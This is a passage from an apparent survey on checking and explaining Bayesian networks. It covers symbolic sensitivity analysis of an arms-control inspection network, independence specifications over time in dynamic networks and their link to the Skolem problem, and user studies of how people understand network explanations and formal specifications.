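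The wet lawns example shows how much such a link can matter. One network distinguishes only rain from no rain, while the other also distinguishes light from heavy rain. Beaumont and Huth report that the probability that one neighbour's lawn is wet, given that the other's is, can differ by up to 0.164 between the two networks. But in the witness for this difference, the probability of rain is 0.1 in the first network and 0.3 in the second. If both networks have the same probability of rain, the difference stays below 0.01. Nearly all of the reported difference therefore comes from the unequal probabilities of rain, not from the second network's extra detail.

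The authentication results have another problem. Beaumont and colleagues write that the number of devices matters most when the inspectors' ability is lowest. One would expect the opposite, because inspectors who cannot recognise tampering gain nothing from examining more devices. The printed detection probabilities are also compatible with the printed differences only if a higher value of the symbol means worse inspectors. Either the code or the description probably swaps "good" and "poor". Authenticating five devices would still be the best option, but the middle row of the table would describe weak inspectors instead of the highly capable ones it is supposed to describe. For capable inspectors, the published equation would give a range from −0.208 to −0.094, so authenticating more devices would help more than the case study suggests.

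### Decisions at a threshold

Beaumont and Huth compute a sensitivity value, which measures how much a conclusion changes when a table changes slightly. By convention, a value below 1 counts as robust. For the table describing the inspectors' ability, the value lies between 1.17 and 3.58, depending on how the host prefers to cheat. This range is wide, but all of it is above 1, so the table needs care whatever the host prefers.

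Beaumont and Huth also compare networks for pools of 10 and 20 devices. Suppose an official acts if the probability of finding tampering exceeds a threshold. The two networks can lead to different decisions for thresholds up to about 0.259. Above that they always agree, but only because neither probability can exceed 0.259, so the official would never act. Beaumont and Huth suggest on this basis that negotiators might settle on ten devices to save money, but the agreement is no evidence that ten devices are as good as twenty.

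### A range or a best guess

The original network makes the three cheating methods equally likely. By the formula above, this gives a probability of about 0.131 that the inspectors find tampering. A single number is easier to use than a range from 0 to 0.197, but here it depends on a guess that nobody can defend. The range makes this ignorance visible but is too wide to settle many decisions. If a negotiator required a probability of at least 0.1, the range would not show whether the inspection achieves it. By the formula, it does if y is below about 0.49. The negotiator would then know to find out whether a cheating host is more likely than not to rely on a surrogate source alone.

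Partial knowledge can narrow the range considerably. Beaumont and colleagues vary several guessed probabilities for the plutonium ratio by up to 0.05 in either direction. The probability of a green light, 0.684 with the original guesses, then stays between 0.658 and 0.710. A sensible host would choose a surrogate source that passes the test, so the guesses about surrogates hardly matter, and most of the variation comes from the guesses about real weapons.

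Uncertainty about the portal monitor matters more. If the inspectors find no tampering, the probability of a green light is 0.561 when the monitor certainly works and 0.789 when it certainly does not. The tool can also calculate the probability that the monitor is failing from the share of inspections that give a green light. If that share were 60 percent, the probability would be 0.171. Beaumont and colleagues advise caution with this figure because it depends on the network's other uncertain numbers.

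The bounds do not show which values within a range are likely. Beaumont explains in *Model-based analysis of nuclear arms control verification processes* that the approach assesses the best case, the worst case and whether something is ever possible, whereas other methods analyse likelihoods. An analyst who thinks a host would probably tamper can either exclude the other possibilities with a constraint or let them affect the bounds as much as if they were likely. The ranges also cover only the entries that the analyst has replaced with symbols, so the published bounds, though they look very precise, still depend on every guess left in the tables as an ordinary number.

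### Speed and size

*Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control* (Beaumont, Evans and colleagues, 2015) presented an earlier version with a simpler inspection network. The later case study shows that the method can handle a large network, but only with few unknowns. Each of its questions leaves at most two numbers free to vary independently in any one network.

Beaumont and Huth do not report how long Z3 took to answer the case study's questions. They timed only the first step, inference with symbols, on 1,000 randomly generated networks. Most runs finished very quickly, though larger networks tended to take somewhat longer. The number of symbols made little difference.

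The size of the formula is a more serious limit. In some analyses that they left out of the case study, the formula filled about 25 megabytes of text, which was too much for Z3. They replaced it with a linear approximation after checking that the error was smaller than the accuracy they wanted. In theory, the memory needed to decide a statement grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but the time may grow exponentially, and the formula can be very long.

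### The solver as a black box

Beaumont and Huth want a tool whose user "neither has to see nor has to understand its inner workings". They take the idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who described a black box that takes in intervals of probabilities, performs the usual calculations and returns intervals. A diplomat may be able to follow a graph but should not have to learn how a theorem prover works. The results also keep their familiar meaning, because every network in the set is an ordinary Bayesian network.

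This argument works well for statements that *may* hold, because the witness supplies a number for every symbol and the analyst can check the result by entering these numbers into standard software. Beaumont and Huth used such checks to test their own code. For statements that *must* hold, there is no example to inspect, so the user has to trust Z3, the code that produced the formula and the translation between them. That may be too much to ask in arms control, where two countries with conflicting interests might both have to accept the result. When the answer is linear in the unknown entries, as it is for the cheating methods, the user can check the statement with a few ordinary queries instead.

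The problems in the case study, however, seem to come from how people set up the questions and read the answers rather than from the solver. For example, they gave one quantity two separate symbols and took "may" for "must". A user can catch such mistakes without knowing how the solver works, but only by understanding the exact question put to it and looking at the witnesses it returns. The witness for the lowest detection probability already contradicts the claim that x hardly matters, because its x lies inside the supposedly safe range and its detection probability is almost zero. The analysts could also have asked Z3 whether any permitted values violate the claim, and it would have returned a counterexample.

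## Independence that must hold over time

The arms inspection network, like all the networks before it, describes a single occasion. Patients, robots and computer systems change over time, and an analyst may expect them to meet a requirement at every moment. A dynamic Bayesian network models such a system by repeating the same variables at each time step. An initial network covers step 0, and a step network gives each variable's parents and probability table at every later step. The parents can come from the same step or the one before. The tables never change, so a short description covers an unlimited number of steps. Hospitals, for example, can use such networks to predict sepsis early.

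### Queries about histories

Langmead, Jha and Clarke proposed temporal logic as a query language for dynamic Bayesian networks in 2006. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and computer scientists have used it since 1977 to reason about programs. *Towards Inference and Learning in Dynamic Bayesian Networks using Generalized Evidence* (Langmead, 2008) gives exact algorithms for a restricted class of networks when the evidence is a temporal formula.

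A doctor might want the probability that a patient's kidneys fail before the infection clears. Standard queries cover the state at one moment or one complete history. The doctor's question covers every history in which the two events occur in that order, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *Generalized Queries and Bayesian Statistical Model Checking in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Langmead describes all of these histories with one formula and a time limit.

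An example from the same paper has two variables, X and Y, with values 0 and 1. The query is the probability that X becomes 1 within two steps and Y stays at 0 until then. X is already 1 at the start with probability 0.8, which satisfies the condition immediately. With probability 0.1, both variables start at 0. A tenth of these histories move to X = 1 at the next step, while the others move to Y = 1 with X still at 0 and fail. All other histories start with X = 0 and Y = 1, and fail immediately. The probability is therefore 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.81.

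For networks with too many states to list, Langmead draws random histories and counts how many satisfy the formula. He reports that this helped choose treatments for 1,000 simulated sepsis patients more accurately than three standard machine-learning methods. Palaniappan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a model checker for the dynamic networks they use to approximate biochemical pathways.

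Each history either satisfies or violates a given formula of Langmead's, and because the formulas have a time limit, a program can tell which after finitely many steps. Independence is a property of the whole distribution at a step, so it cannot be checked on a single history. Aghamov and colleagues build temporal formulas from independence statements and set no time limit.

### A system with secrets

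In their example, some components of a system can access only low-security information, while others can also access high-security information. Each step has a low-security input L, a high-security input H, a public output O and a secret output S. Within a step, O depends on L, and S depends on H. The next L depends only on the previous L and O. In the example table, it is 1 with probability 0.8 if both were 0, and with probability 1 if both were 1. To complete the example, we assume that the high-security components can access everything from the previous step, so the next H depends on all four previous values, and that O and S have no other parents.

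Aghamov and colleagues give three examples of specifications, where ⊥ means "is independent of", □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", that is, at some step:

- □(O ⊥ S | L): at every step, the public output is independent of the secret, given the low-security input.
- ◇¬(X ⊥ Y | Z): at some step, X and Y are not independent given Z.
- □((I ⊥ J) → (P ⊥ Q)): whenever two inputs I and J are independent, so are the outputs P and Q.

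If ⊥ stands for d-separation, each statement in round brackets is like BayesL's IDP, except that the checker must re-evaluate it at every step.

To check the first specification, one unfolds the network into an ordinary graph, with numbers for the steps:

- At step 0, the graph has two separate pieces, L₀ → O₀ and H₀ → S₀. No trail connects the output with the secret.
- At step 1, the trail O₁ ← L₁ ← O₀ → H₁ → S₁ connects them, because the first public output affects both of the next inputs. Evidence on L₁ closes it. It also closes every other trail, since L₁ is O₁'s only parent.
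- At step 2, there are many more trails through the two earlier steps, but they all leave O₂ through L₂, which is again evidence.

The same argument works at every later step, so the specification holds. Without the evidence on L, output and secret are independent at step 0 but not d-separated at step 1, so checking only the initial network would not have revealed the problem.

Aghamov and colleagues mention an application to non-interference, the security requirement that secrets must not affect what the public can see. The specification doesn't quite capture this requirement. Suppose a designer adds an arrow from S to the next L, so that low-security components read the last secret. The specification still holds, because L₁ still blocks every trail from O₁, but the public output now depends on the previous secret. The statement "the next output is independent of the current secret, given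 the current low-security input" is true of the original graph and false after the change. It compares different steps, and Aghamov and colleagues suggest extending their language to allow such statements.

Because independence is symmetric, the specification can also fail without a leak. If the next O also depended on the previous O, the trail O₁ ← O₀ → H₁ → S₁ would be open, even though information would pass only from public to secret, which the security rules allow.

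### Checking the graph for all steps

The security example is so simple that one argument covers every step. A general algorithm can't unfold a network forever, so the one by Aghamov and colleagues keeps a summary of the past. For each pair of current variables, it records whether a trail without colliders connects them through earlier steps. It then gives each connected pair an extra common parent. The summary can leave out trails with colliders because a past collider matters only when current evidence descends from it, and the trail can then detour through that evidence.

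At step 1 of the security example, the only such pair is L and H. The summary is therefore the graph O ← L ← U → H → S, where the extra node U stands for everything that came before. The summary is the same at step 2 and at every later step, so a single d-separation test on this five-node graph is enough to check independence at all steps after the first.

Each summary depends only on the previous one and the step network. Four variables form six pairs, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 different summaries after step 0. One of them must eventually recur, and from then on the answers repeat in a cycle.

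The cycle can be very long. Aghamov and colleagues construct a network from rings of variables. A ring of two variables returns to its starting position every two steps, and a ring of three every three. Two further variables, A and B, are connected only by a trail that goes back to step 0 and passes through one collider per ring. The evidence opens a ring's collider only when the ring is in its starting position. With these two rings, the trail is therefore open at steps 0, 6, 12 and so on, and closed at all others. (They write that A and B are independent at exactly these steps, but their own argument shows the opposite. The complexity results still hold, because a formula can contain "not".) With one ring for each of the first ten primes, the network has 140 variables, and the pattern repeats only every 6.5 billion steps.

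The algorithm has to store only one summary at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. If each clock has its own set of accepted positions, deciding whether all the clocks ever accept at the same step is NP-complete. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether two variables ever stop being d-separated, and coNP-hard to decide whether they always stay d-separated.

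All of this depends on arrows into the rings that exist only at step 0. If every arrow of the initial network also connects the same two variables within each later step, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. In such a network with n variables, a trail without colliders that goes back more than n² steps must pass through the same pair of variables at two different steps. Removing the part in between leaves a shorter trail with the same ends, so the answers stop changing after at most n² steps. The security example meets this condition, and an analyst can check whether another network does by comparing its initial graph with its step graph.

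### Checking the probabilities

An analyst can find independence that comes only from the numbers in the tables by unfolding the network up to any given step and computing the probabilities, which takes the usual amount of computation for exact inference. Checking all steps, with no upper limit, leads to the Skolem problem, which number theorists have not solved in nearly a century.

The Skolem problem concerns linear recurrences, sequences in which a fixed rule computes each term from a fixed number of earlier ones. That number is the order of the recurrence. An example of order 2 is

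uₙ₊₂ = 2uₙ₊₁ − 3uₙ

The sequence that starts with 11 and 12 continues −9, −54, −81, 0. The one that starts with 1 and 1 continues −1, −5, −7, 1, 23, 43, 17, −95. This second sequence never reaches zero because the rule subtracts three times an odd number from an even number, so every term is odd.

The Skolem problem is to decide, for any linear recurrence, whether it ever reaches zero. Computing the terms one by one will find a zero if there is one, but otherwise it never ends unless someone proves that there is no zero, as the argument about odd numbers does. The positions of the zeros always consist of a finite set and finitely many regularly spaced series. But *The Skolem Problem in rings of positive characteristic* (2025) explains that there is no known way to compute a bound on the finite set, so nobody knows how many terms to check before stopping.

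Algorithms exist for orders up to four. *On the Complexity of the Skolem Problem at Low Orders* (2025) shows that an efficient randomised algorithm can decide these cases, with a small chance of reporting a zero that isn't there. Order five is open, according to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026). An algorithm for all orders exists, but it depends on an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) calls the algorithm impractical, and without the conjecture it might never stop or give a wrong answer.

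Aghamov and colleagues show how to turn any recurrence into a dynamic network in which two variables, X and Y, are independent at step n exactly when the term uₙ is 0. For the sequence that starts with 11 and 12, their construction can use a three-state Markov chain, with transition probabilities chosen so that the chain is in its first state at step n with probability 1/3 + uₙ / (69 × 9ⁿ). This probability is above 1/3 when uₙ is positive and below 1/3 when uₙ is negative.

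The network adds a fair coin Y, which it tosses again at every step. If Y is 1, the chain moves as usual. If Y is 0, the network picks one of the three states at random. X is 1 when the chain is in its first state. Given Y = 0, the probability of X = 1 is exactly 1/3. Given Y = 1, it is 1/3 + uₙ / (69 × 18ⁿ), where 9 has become 18 because each earlier toss had an even chance of erasing the chain's history. The difference between the two probabilities is the effect of Y on X:

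| Step | Term of the sequence | Effect of Y on the probability that X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.0097 |
| 2 | −9 | −0.00040 |
| 3 | −54 | −0.00013 |
| 4 | −81 | −0.000011 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 243 | 0.0000001 |

X and Y are independent at step 5, although the graph has an arrow from Y to X at every step. With the sequence that starts with 1 and 1, they would never be independent.

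An algorithm that could always decide whether two variables are eventually independent would therefore solve the Skolem problem. The networks can be small, since a recurrence of order five needs only five two-valued variables per step. Keeping the initial arrows at later steps makes the graph problem easy, but it does not make this problem easier. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, but finding one would take a breakthrough in number theory.

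### What an analyst can still find out

A guarantee based on the graph alone holds however the tables change, so the owner of the security system could retrain every component without repeating the check, as long as the arrows stayed the same.

A failure of d-separation at some step does not prove dependence, and it is weaker evidence of dependence than in an ordinary network. Meek's theorem shows that in an ordinary network almost all probability tables produce dependence when d-separation fails, but this result does not carry over directly to dynamic networks. His proof uses tables that switch off all influences except those along one trail. In a dynamic network, the same table applies at every later step, so the proof cannot switch the same arrow off at one step and on at another. Aghamov and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for dynamic networks but have not proved it.

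The analyst can then check the actual probabilities, but whether an exact answer is possible depends on the specification. The hardness result concerns whether variables are *eventually* independent; whether they are *always* independent is decidable, because the quantities that must be zero for independence are linear recurrences, and a recurrence that starts with enough zeros stays at zero forever. In the example of order 2, two zeros in a row would be enough. For a network with four two-valued variables, the order is at most 136, so an exact check of the first 136 steps is enough to establish independence at every step. With ten such variables, the limit rises to about 525,000 steps.

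This settles the first two of the three specifications, at least for small networks. The third remains as hard as the Skolem problem, because checking it requires determining at which steps the two inputs are independent.

An analyst may also not need exact independence. In the coin example, the effect of Y on X stays below 0.001 from step 2 onward, and for many purposes it would not matter whether it ever reaches zero. In a security system, however, someone who collects the public outputs of many steps could combine many weak dependences, so limiting the dependence at each step does not limit how much they learn in total.

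## What people understand when a network is explained to them

Every method described so far produces output that an analyst has to read, such as a probability, a counterexample or a formula marked true. Most experiments on how people respond to explanations of networks ask participants whether they feel they understand the model and whether they trust it. These ratings matter to anyone who wants clinicians to use a network. But people can feel sure and be wrong, so an experimenter who wants to measure understanding has to ask questions that have right answers.

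### A quiz, then ratings

Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, report what they believe is the largest study of how the public understands explained networks. They recruited 124 people online, most of whom had little experience with Bayesian networks. All had at least a technical or community college education. An introduction with pictures and a video explained nodes, arrows and probability tables, and showed how evidence changes the probabilities. Participants then took a quiz with five multiple-choice questions:

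| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What is the study for? | 95.9% |
| What does a Bayesian network model? | 98.3% |
| Which of these is an example of a node? | 65.3% |
| Which causal statement matches the graph? | 84.3% |
| Can an abnormal X-ray change the probabilities of other variables? | 85.1% |

The first two questions mainly check attention. In the last question, 15 people answered that the X-ray could not affect anything else because no arrow leaves its node. They would presumably also deny that a strong letter is any evidence of a student's intelligence. But 103 of 121 people answered this question correctly after a short introduction, which is encouraging. The question about nodes was harder, and 22 people chose "the probability that a patient has lung cancer" instead of a variable. Anyone who confuses a variable with its probability will struggle with a formula that contains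 both.

In the main part, each participant saw one of two cases from a simplified version of the insurance network. In one case, a car has anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs are around ten thousand dollars. This evidence raises the probability of severe damage from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. Participants rated the prediction alone, then saw an explanation and rated that. The explanation describes separate paths by which the evidence affects the variable in question. In one path, anti-lock brakes make a mild accident more likely and high medical costs make a severe one more likely. Their combined effect slightly favors a severe accident, so severe damage becomes "weakly" more likely.

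Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but their study cannot establish this. All participants first saw the prediction without the explanation, there was no control group that never saw the explanation, and the paper reports no significance test. Participants also rated whether the *prediction* was clear and justified before they saw the explanation, but whether the *explanation* was clear and helpful afterwards, so the ratings cannot show an improvement.

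Only the quiz measured understanding, and participants took it before they saw the explanation. Babakov and colleagues also removed the 25 people who got fewer than four answers right, along with 11 others who had rushed or given unusable responses. The favourable ratings therefore come from the 88 people who had followed the introduction best. Nobody tested whether these people could predict, for example, how the network's output would change if the car did have airbags.

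The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several participants noticed that the text described a change as weak while the picture showed a large one. The text described the effect of one path, but the picture showed the probabilities given all the evidence. Others asked how much each fact had contributed, why the explanation grouped certain facts together, and where the initial probabilities came from. Some wanted to change the evidence and see how the prediction changed.

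The study's introduction also didn't explain how two possible causes of the same finding compete, one of the hardest parts of reasoning with a network, because this might be too difficult for the public. The test cases include it nevertheless. Missing airbags, for example, could account for some of the driver's medical costs, which would make the costs a weaker sign of a severe accident. The same kind of reasoning explains why abnormal faeces can make swine fever less likely, so an explanation is most useful for the reasoning that the introduction left out.

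*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) had introduced this type of explanation and compared it with an earlier one. Participants found the new explanations more helpful, though some complained of too much detail. The subtitle mentions an evaluation in the medical domain, but Babakov and colleagues report that the 25 participants worked in computer science and engineering. The paper leaves a study with clinicians to future work.

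### Detectives and clinicians

In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), Butz, Schulz and colleagues compared several explanations of one network. They give interim results from 20 people, three of whom claimed basic knowledge of Bayesian networks and eight of whom had never heard of them. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022) is the later journal article on this research.

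The participants played the leading detective in a possible murder. Mark is dead and has stab wounds, and Jane has testified that she had a knife. The detective's assistants hand over notes about the case in different formats, all produced from the same network:

- the plain network, presented as if it were one more explanation
- a tree of arguments that lead from the evidence to a conclusion
- a set of scenarios, each a possible story of what happened
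- a table with three levels of detail about the effects of the evidence
- a text in ordinary language about the most probable explanation

Participants found the plain network and the scenarios easiest to understand, and 11 of the 20 said the plain network gave them the most insight. Twelve people drew a conclusion from the scenarios without doubts, while 13 could not draw one from the table. Eight people voted the text format, which Butz had helped to develop, the most confusing. Some found its language unnatural and others found it too long.

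Butz and colleagues point out that their results record only what participants thought they understood, so a detective who confidently accused the wrong person would count as a success. The scenarios also had an advantage, because the murder network came from a paper that introduced the scenario method. The survey is still useful to designers of explanations, because participants repeatedly asked what the arrows, colours and percentages meant, which shows that an explanation can add notation that itself needs explaining.

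Butz (2024) explains in *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* that the group used a detective story instead of a medical case because medical professionals were hard to recruit, especially during the pandemic, and anyone could follow the story. This makes the survey easier to run but less relevant to clinicians, who know the subject of their networks and may be able to fill gaps in an explanation.

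Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) designed the explanations in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* for clinicians. Their method identifies the evidence that supports or contradicts a prediction and the intermediate variables through which the information flows. For a student with a C and a high Test score, the first level of the explanation would show that both findings make a hard course more likely. The second level would identify Intelligence as the variable that connects the Test score to the rest of the network, and the third would show that the score makes high intelligence more likely. The table in the detective survey came from an earlier version of this method.

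According to Babakov and colleagues, Kyrimi and colleagues introduced their method to 16 medical experts. Other groups' results are less favourable. The earlier version was the most confusing format in the detective survey, and the 2020 version did worse than the new method in the factor-argument study. But neither study tested clinicians, and an explanation that starts with a short answer and adds detail on request may suit a busy doctor better than a volunteer who must read it all. Orlowska surveyed ten clinicians in Pavia about a Bayesian network and two other explanation tools, again to learn about their perceptions and preferences.

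### Building a network to answer a question

The BARD experiments measured whether people gave correct answers. BARD is a web application in which small groups build a causal Bayesian network and write a report based on it. It uses a version of the Delphi method, in which people first work alone, then see each other's anonymous contributions and revise their own. A US intelligence research agency funded its development because intelligence analysts usually work alone and make the same mistakes with probabilities as everyone else.

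*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a test of the whole system. The BARD team randomly assigned 256 people to one of 25 teams with BARD or to a control group of 58 individuals, who used Google's office software. The control group also learned pen-and-paper methods sufficient to solve every problem exactly. All participants worked on three problems over five weeks. Markers who did not know who had written each answer gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations that a sound justification should include.

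The team measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the control group:

| Problem | Main difficulty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | None, similar to a textbook exercise | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error | One cause makes another less likely | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Two pieces of evidence are not independent | 1.4 |

These effects are above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. On average, the teams earned 41 percent of the available points and the controls 17 percent. The scores are low partly because even people with correct answers rarely write down every observation that earns a point.

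The networks' contribution is harder to measure because the BARD experiment compared teams with individuals. On average, about five members of each team took part each week. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people scores about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. A team that only identified and submitted its best member's report would therefore show an effect of about 1.2 without any special software. The experiment did not include groups that used ordinary office software.

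An earlier experiment by the same team fills part of this gap. Individuals who used BARD alone earned 48 percent of the points, compared with 32 percent for individuals with a word processor and general advice on critical thinking. The effect size was 0.8, or 1.4 counting only answers to explicit questions. This is good evidence that building a network helps people reason correctly, although BARD's templates and training may have contributed. In another experiment, people improved the structure of their networks after seeing other proposals, which suggests that sharing proposals within groups also helps.

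The participants were not intelligence analysts. The team recruited them through social media and university channels, and about half of each group dropped out. The problems were also tidier than real intelligence work because their text supplied the probabilities. Participants could enter these into a network and let the software combine them, whereas a real analyst would first have to estimate them.

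More importantly for transparency, the participants built their own networks, so they knew why each arrow was there, unlike an auditor who receives someone else's network. BARD also generates a text about the network's main features, but the team did not measure how much this text helped. The experiments therefore support using a network to work out what follows from one's own beliefs, but they provide little evidence about how well people understand a network they did not build.

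### Judging a formal specification

Researchers often describe formal specifications as interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None of these papers tested the claim on anyone other than its authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". The 62 participants judged specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it avoids the red players, reaches the flag and brings it home. A specification is valid if every plan that satisfies it wins the game. For example, "blue always stays away from red and eventually reaches the flag" is invalid, because a plan could satisfy it without bringing the flag home.

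Each participant judged 30 cases and could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. On average, participants were right 45 percent of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33 percent, but always answering "valid" would average 50 percent, because half of the cases in the pool were valid.

People tended to answer "valid". They were right more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but wrong much more often than right when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering all the plans the specification allowed. They found a similar tendency when they reanalysed an earlier experiment on a related logic.

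The format varied from case to case, so the same participant might see a formula, then an English version, then a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This group had only 13 people, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general.

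Not all of this applies to Bayesian networks. The participants had to do by hand what a model checker does automatically, and their mistakes are a good reason to leave that work to an algorithm. Someone who stops at the first winning plan will miss the kind of case that a SAT solver finds when it searches for a counterexample to a lending rule.

But a person still has to decide whether the formula guarantees what they want, which Siu's participants found very hard. The security specification for dynamic networks can hold even if a secret affects the next public output. The specification that lets a robot stay away from home has the same kind of gap.

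The 45 percent figure does not carry over to analysts reading BayesL formulas. Participants learned the game and the notation in a single session, while analysts may work with one network for months. In studies of the specification language Z, which Siu and colleagues summarise, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. However, the capture-the-flag specifications contained no probabilities, while BayesL formulas often contain conditional probabilities, which create further difficulties.

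### From a question to an action

An analyst who uses a query language has to choose a property, write it as a formula, read the verdict and act on it. The analyst can misunderstand something at any of these steps, and the experiments are more informative about some steps than others.

Participants did not have to choose which property to check in the BARD problems, because the questions were supplied. The comments in Babakov's study suggest that people can think of good questions when a result surprises them. Some participants wondered why the network treated "no damage" as the most likely outcome before any evidence, since even a minor accident usually leaves a scratch. An analyst could turn this doubt into a specification and check it against records. But surprise is an unreliable guide, because a wrong table can produce plausible answers. BayesL's benchmark file, for example, seems to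 contain a grade table with two entries swapped, which changes the results too little for anyone to notice by intuition. Asking experts what they expect before they see any results, as the swine fever group did, makes the choice of property less dependent on surprise.

**Writing the formula.** Siu and colleagues also summarise experiments by Greenman and colleagues with students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. Participants usually translated formulas into English well, but made many mistakes when they translated English into formulas. Some misunderstood operators such as "until", and others left out an "always" or added one.

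With probabilities, an easy mistake is to swap the event and the evidence. Suppose an analyst wants to check that strong letters and high intelligence usually go together, and writes one of these two formulas:

P(Letter = strong | Intelligence = high) > 0.5

P(Intelligence = high | Letter = strong) > 0.5

The first formula is true, with a probability of 0.768, and the second is false, with a probability of 0.458. Whole numbers make the difference easier to see. Of 1,000 students, 300 are highly intelligent, 502 get a strong letter, and 230 are in both groups. The first probability is the share of highly intelligent students who get a strong letter, about 230 of 300. The second is the share of students with a strong letter who are highly intelligent, about 230 of 502. A query tool could print these counts next to each formula.

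*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a similar tool for temporal logic, a debugger that produces an example of behaviour that satisfies a formula. Users compare the example with what they meant, revise the formula and try again. The developers found this useful even for people with a background in logic, but they relied on their own work with the tool, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

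Language models could also write the formulas or turn the results into prose. Error rates for these two tasks should be measured separately because the mistakes have different consequences. If a language model swaps the event and the evidence, the checker correctly answers the wrong question, and the answer doesn't reveal the swap. Tests should therefore compare the formula's meaning with the original question, not just check that the formula runs. For results, it is safer to have a program copy the numbers into a fixed sentence, which would have prevented the many mismatches between BayesL's written answers and its computed results.

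People can understand a formula's literal meaning without knowing what it guarantees. This would explain why Greenman's participants translated formulas into English quite well, while Siu's participants were not noticeably better at judging formulas when given an English version. Replacing "IDP" with "is independent of" in BayesL would make a formula easier to read, but the reader could still assume that a failed test proves dependence.

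Familiar words can even mislead readers. In the experiments with Z, when specifications referred to real things, trained computer scientists reasoned from what they knew about those things instead of from the specification. The variables of a Bayesian network are nearly always named after real things too. A reader who knows that professors write strong letters for bright students may think the second formula above must be true and distrust the checker when it returns false.

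Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they cannot just approve the only one they see. They also suggest presenting examples of behaviour alongside the specification. Both ideas would be easy to adapt to networks. For a threshold query, the tool could show the computed probability as well as "true", so that the analyst sees how narrowly the network passed. Siu and colleagues recommend testing such improvements before claiming that they work.

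Developers of medical networks care about trust because clinicians are unlikely to use a model they do not trust. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. An explanation of the insurance network can describe the calculation faithfully even if the probability tables are wrong, and might then persuade people to rely on a bad prediction. Babakov and colleagues did not show participants a deliberately faulty network, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether the explanation would have helped participants reject one. Babakov and colleagues also acknowledge that people might answer differently if they had to rely on the prediction and were responsible for the outcome.

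None of the experiments described here compares analysts who have a formal query or verification tool for a Bayesian network with analysts who do not. Researchers could do this by giving both groups the same networks, some with planted errors such as swapped table entries, a reversed arrow or a missing dependence. The analysts would decide whether to use each network, repair it or ask an expert. The researchers could count how many faulty networks each group accepted and how many sound ones it rejected, and compare these counts with the analysts' confidence. To find out where the process fails, they could give some analysts ready-made formulas and let others write their own. If both groups found the same errors but only one repaired them correctly, the problem would be in acting on the verdict.
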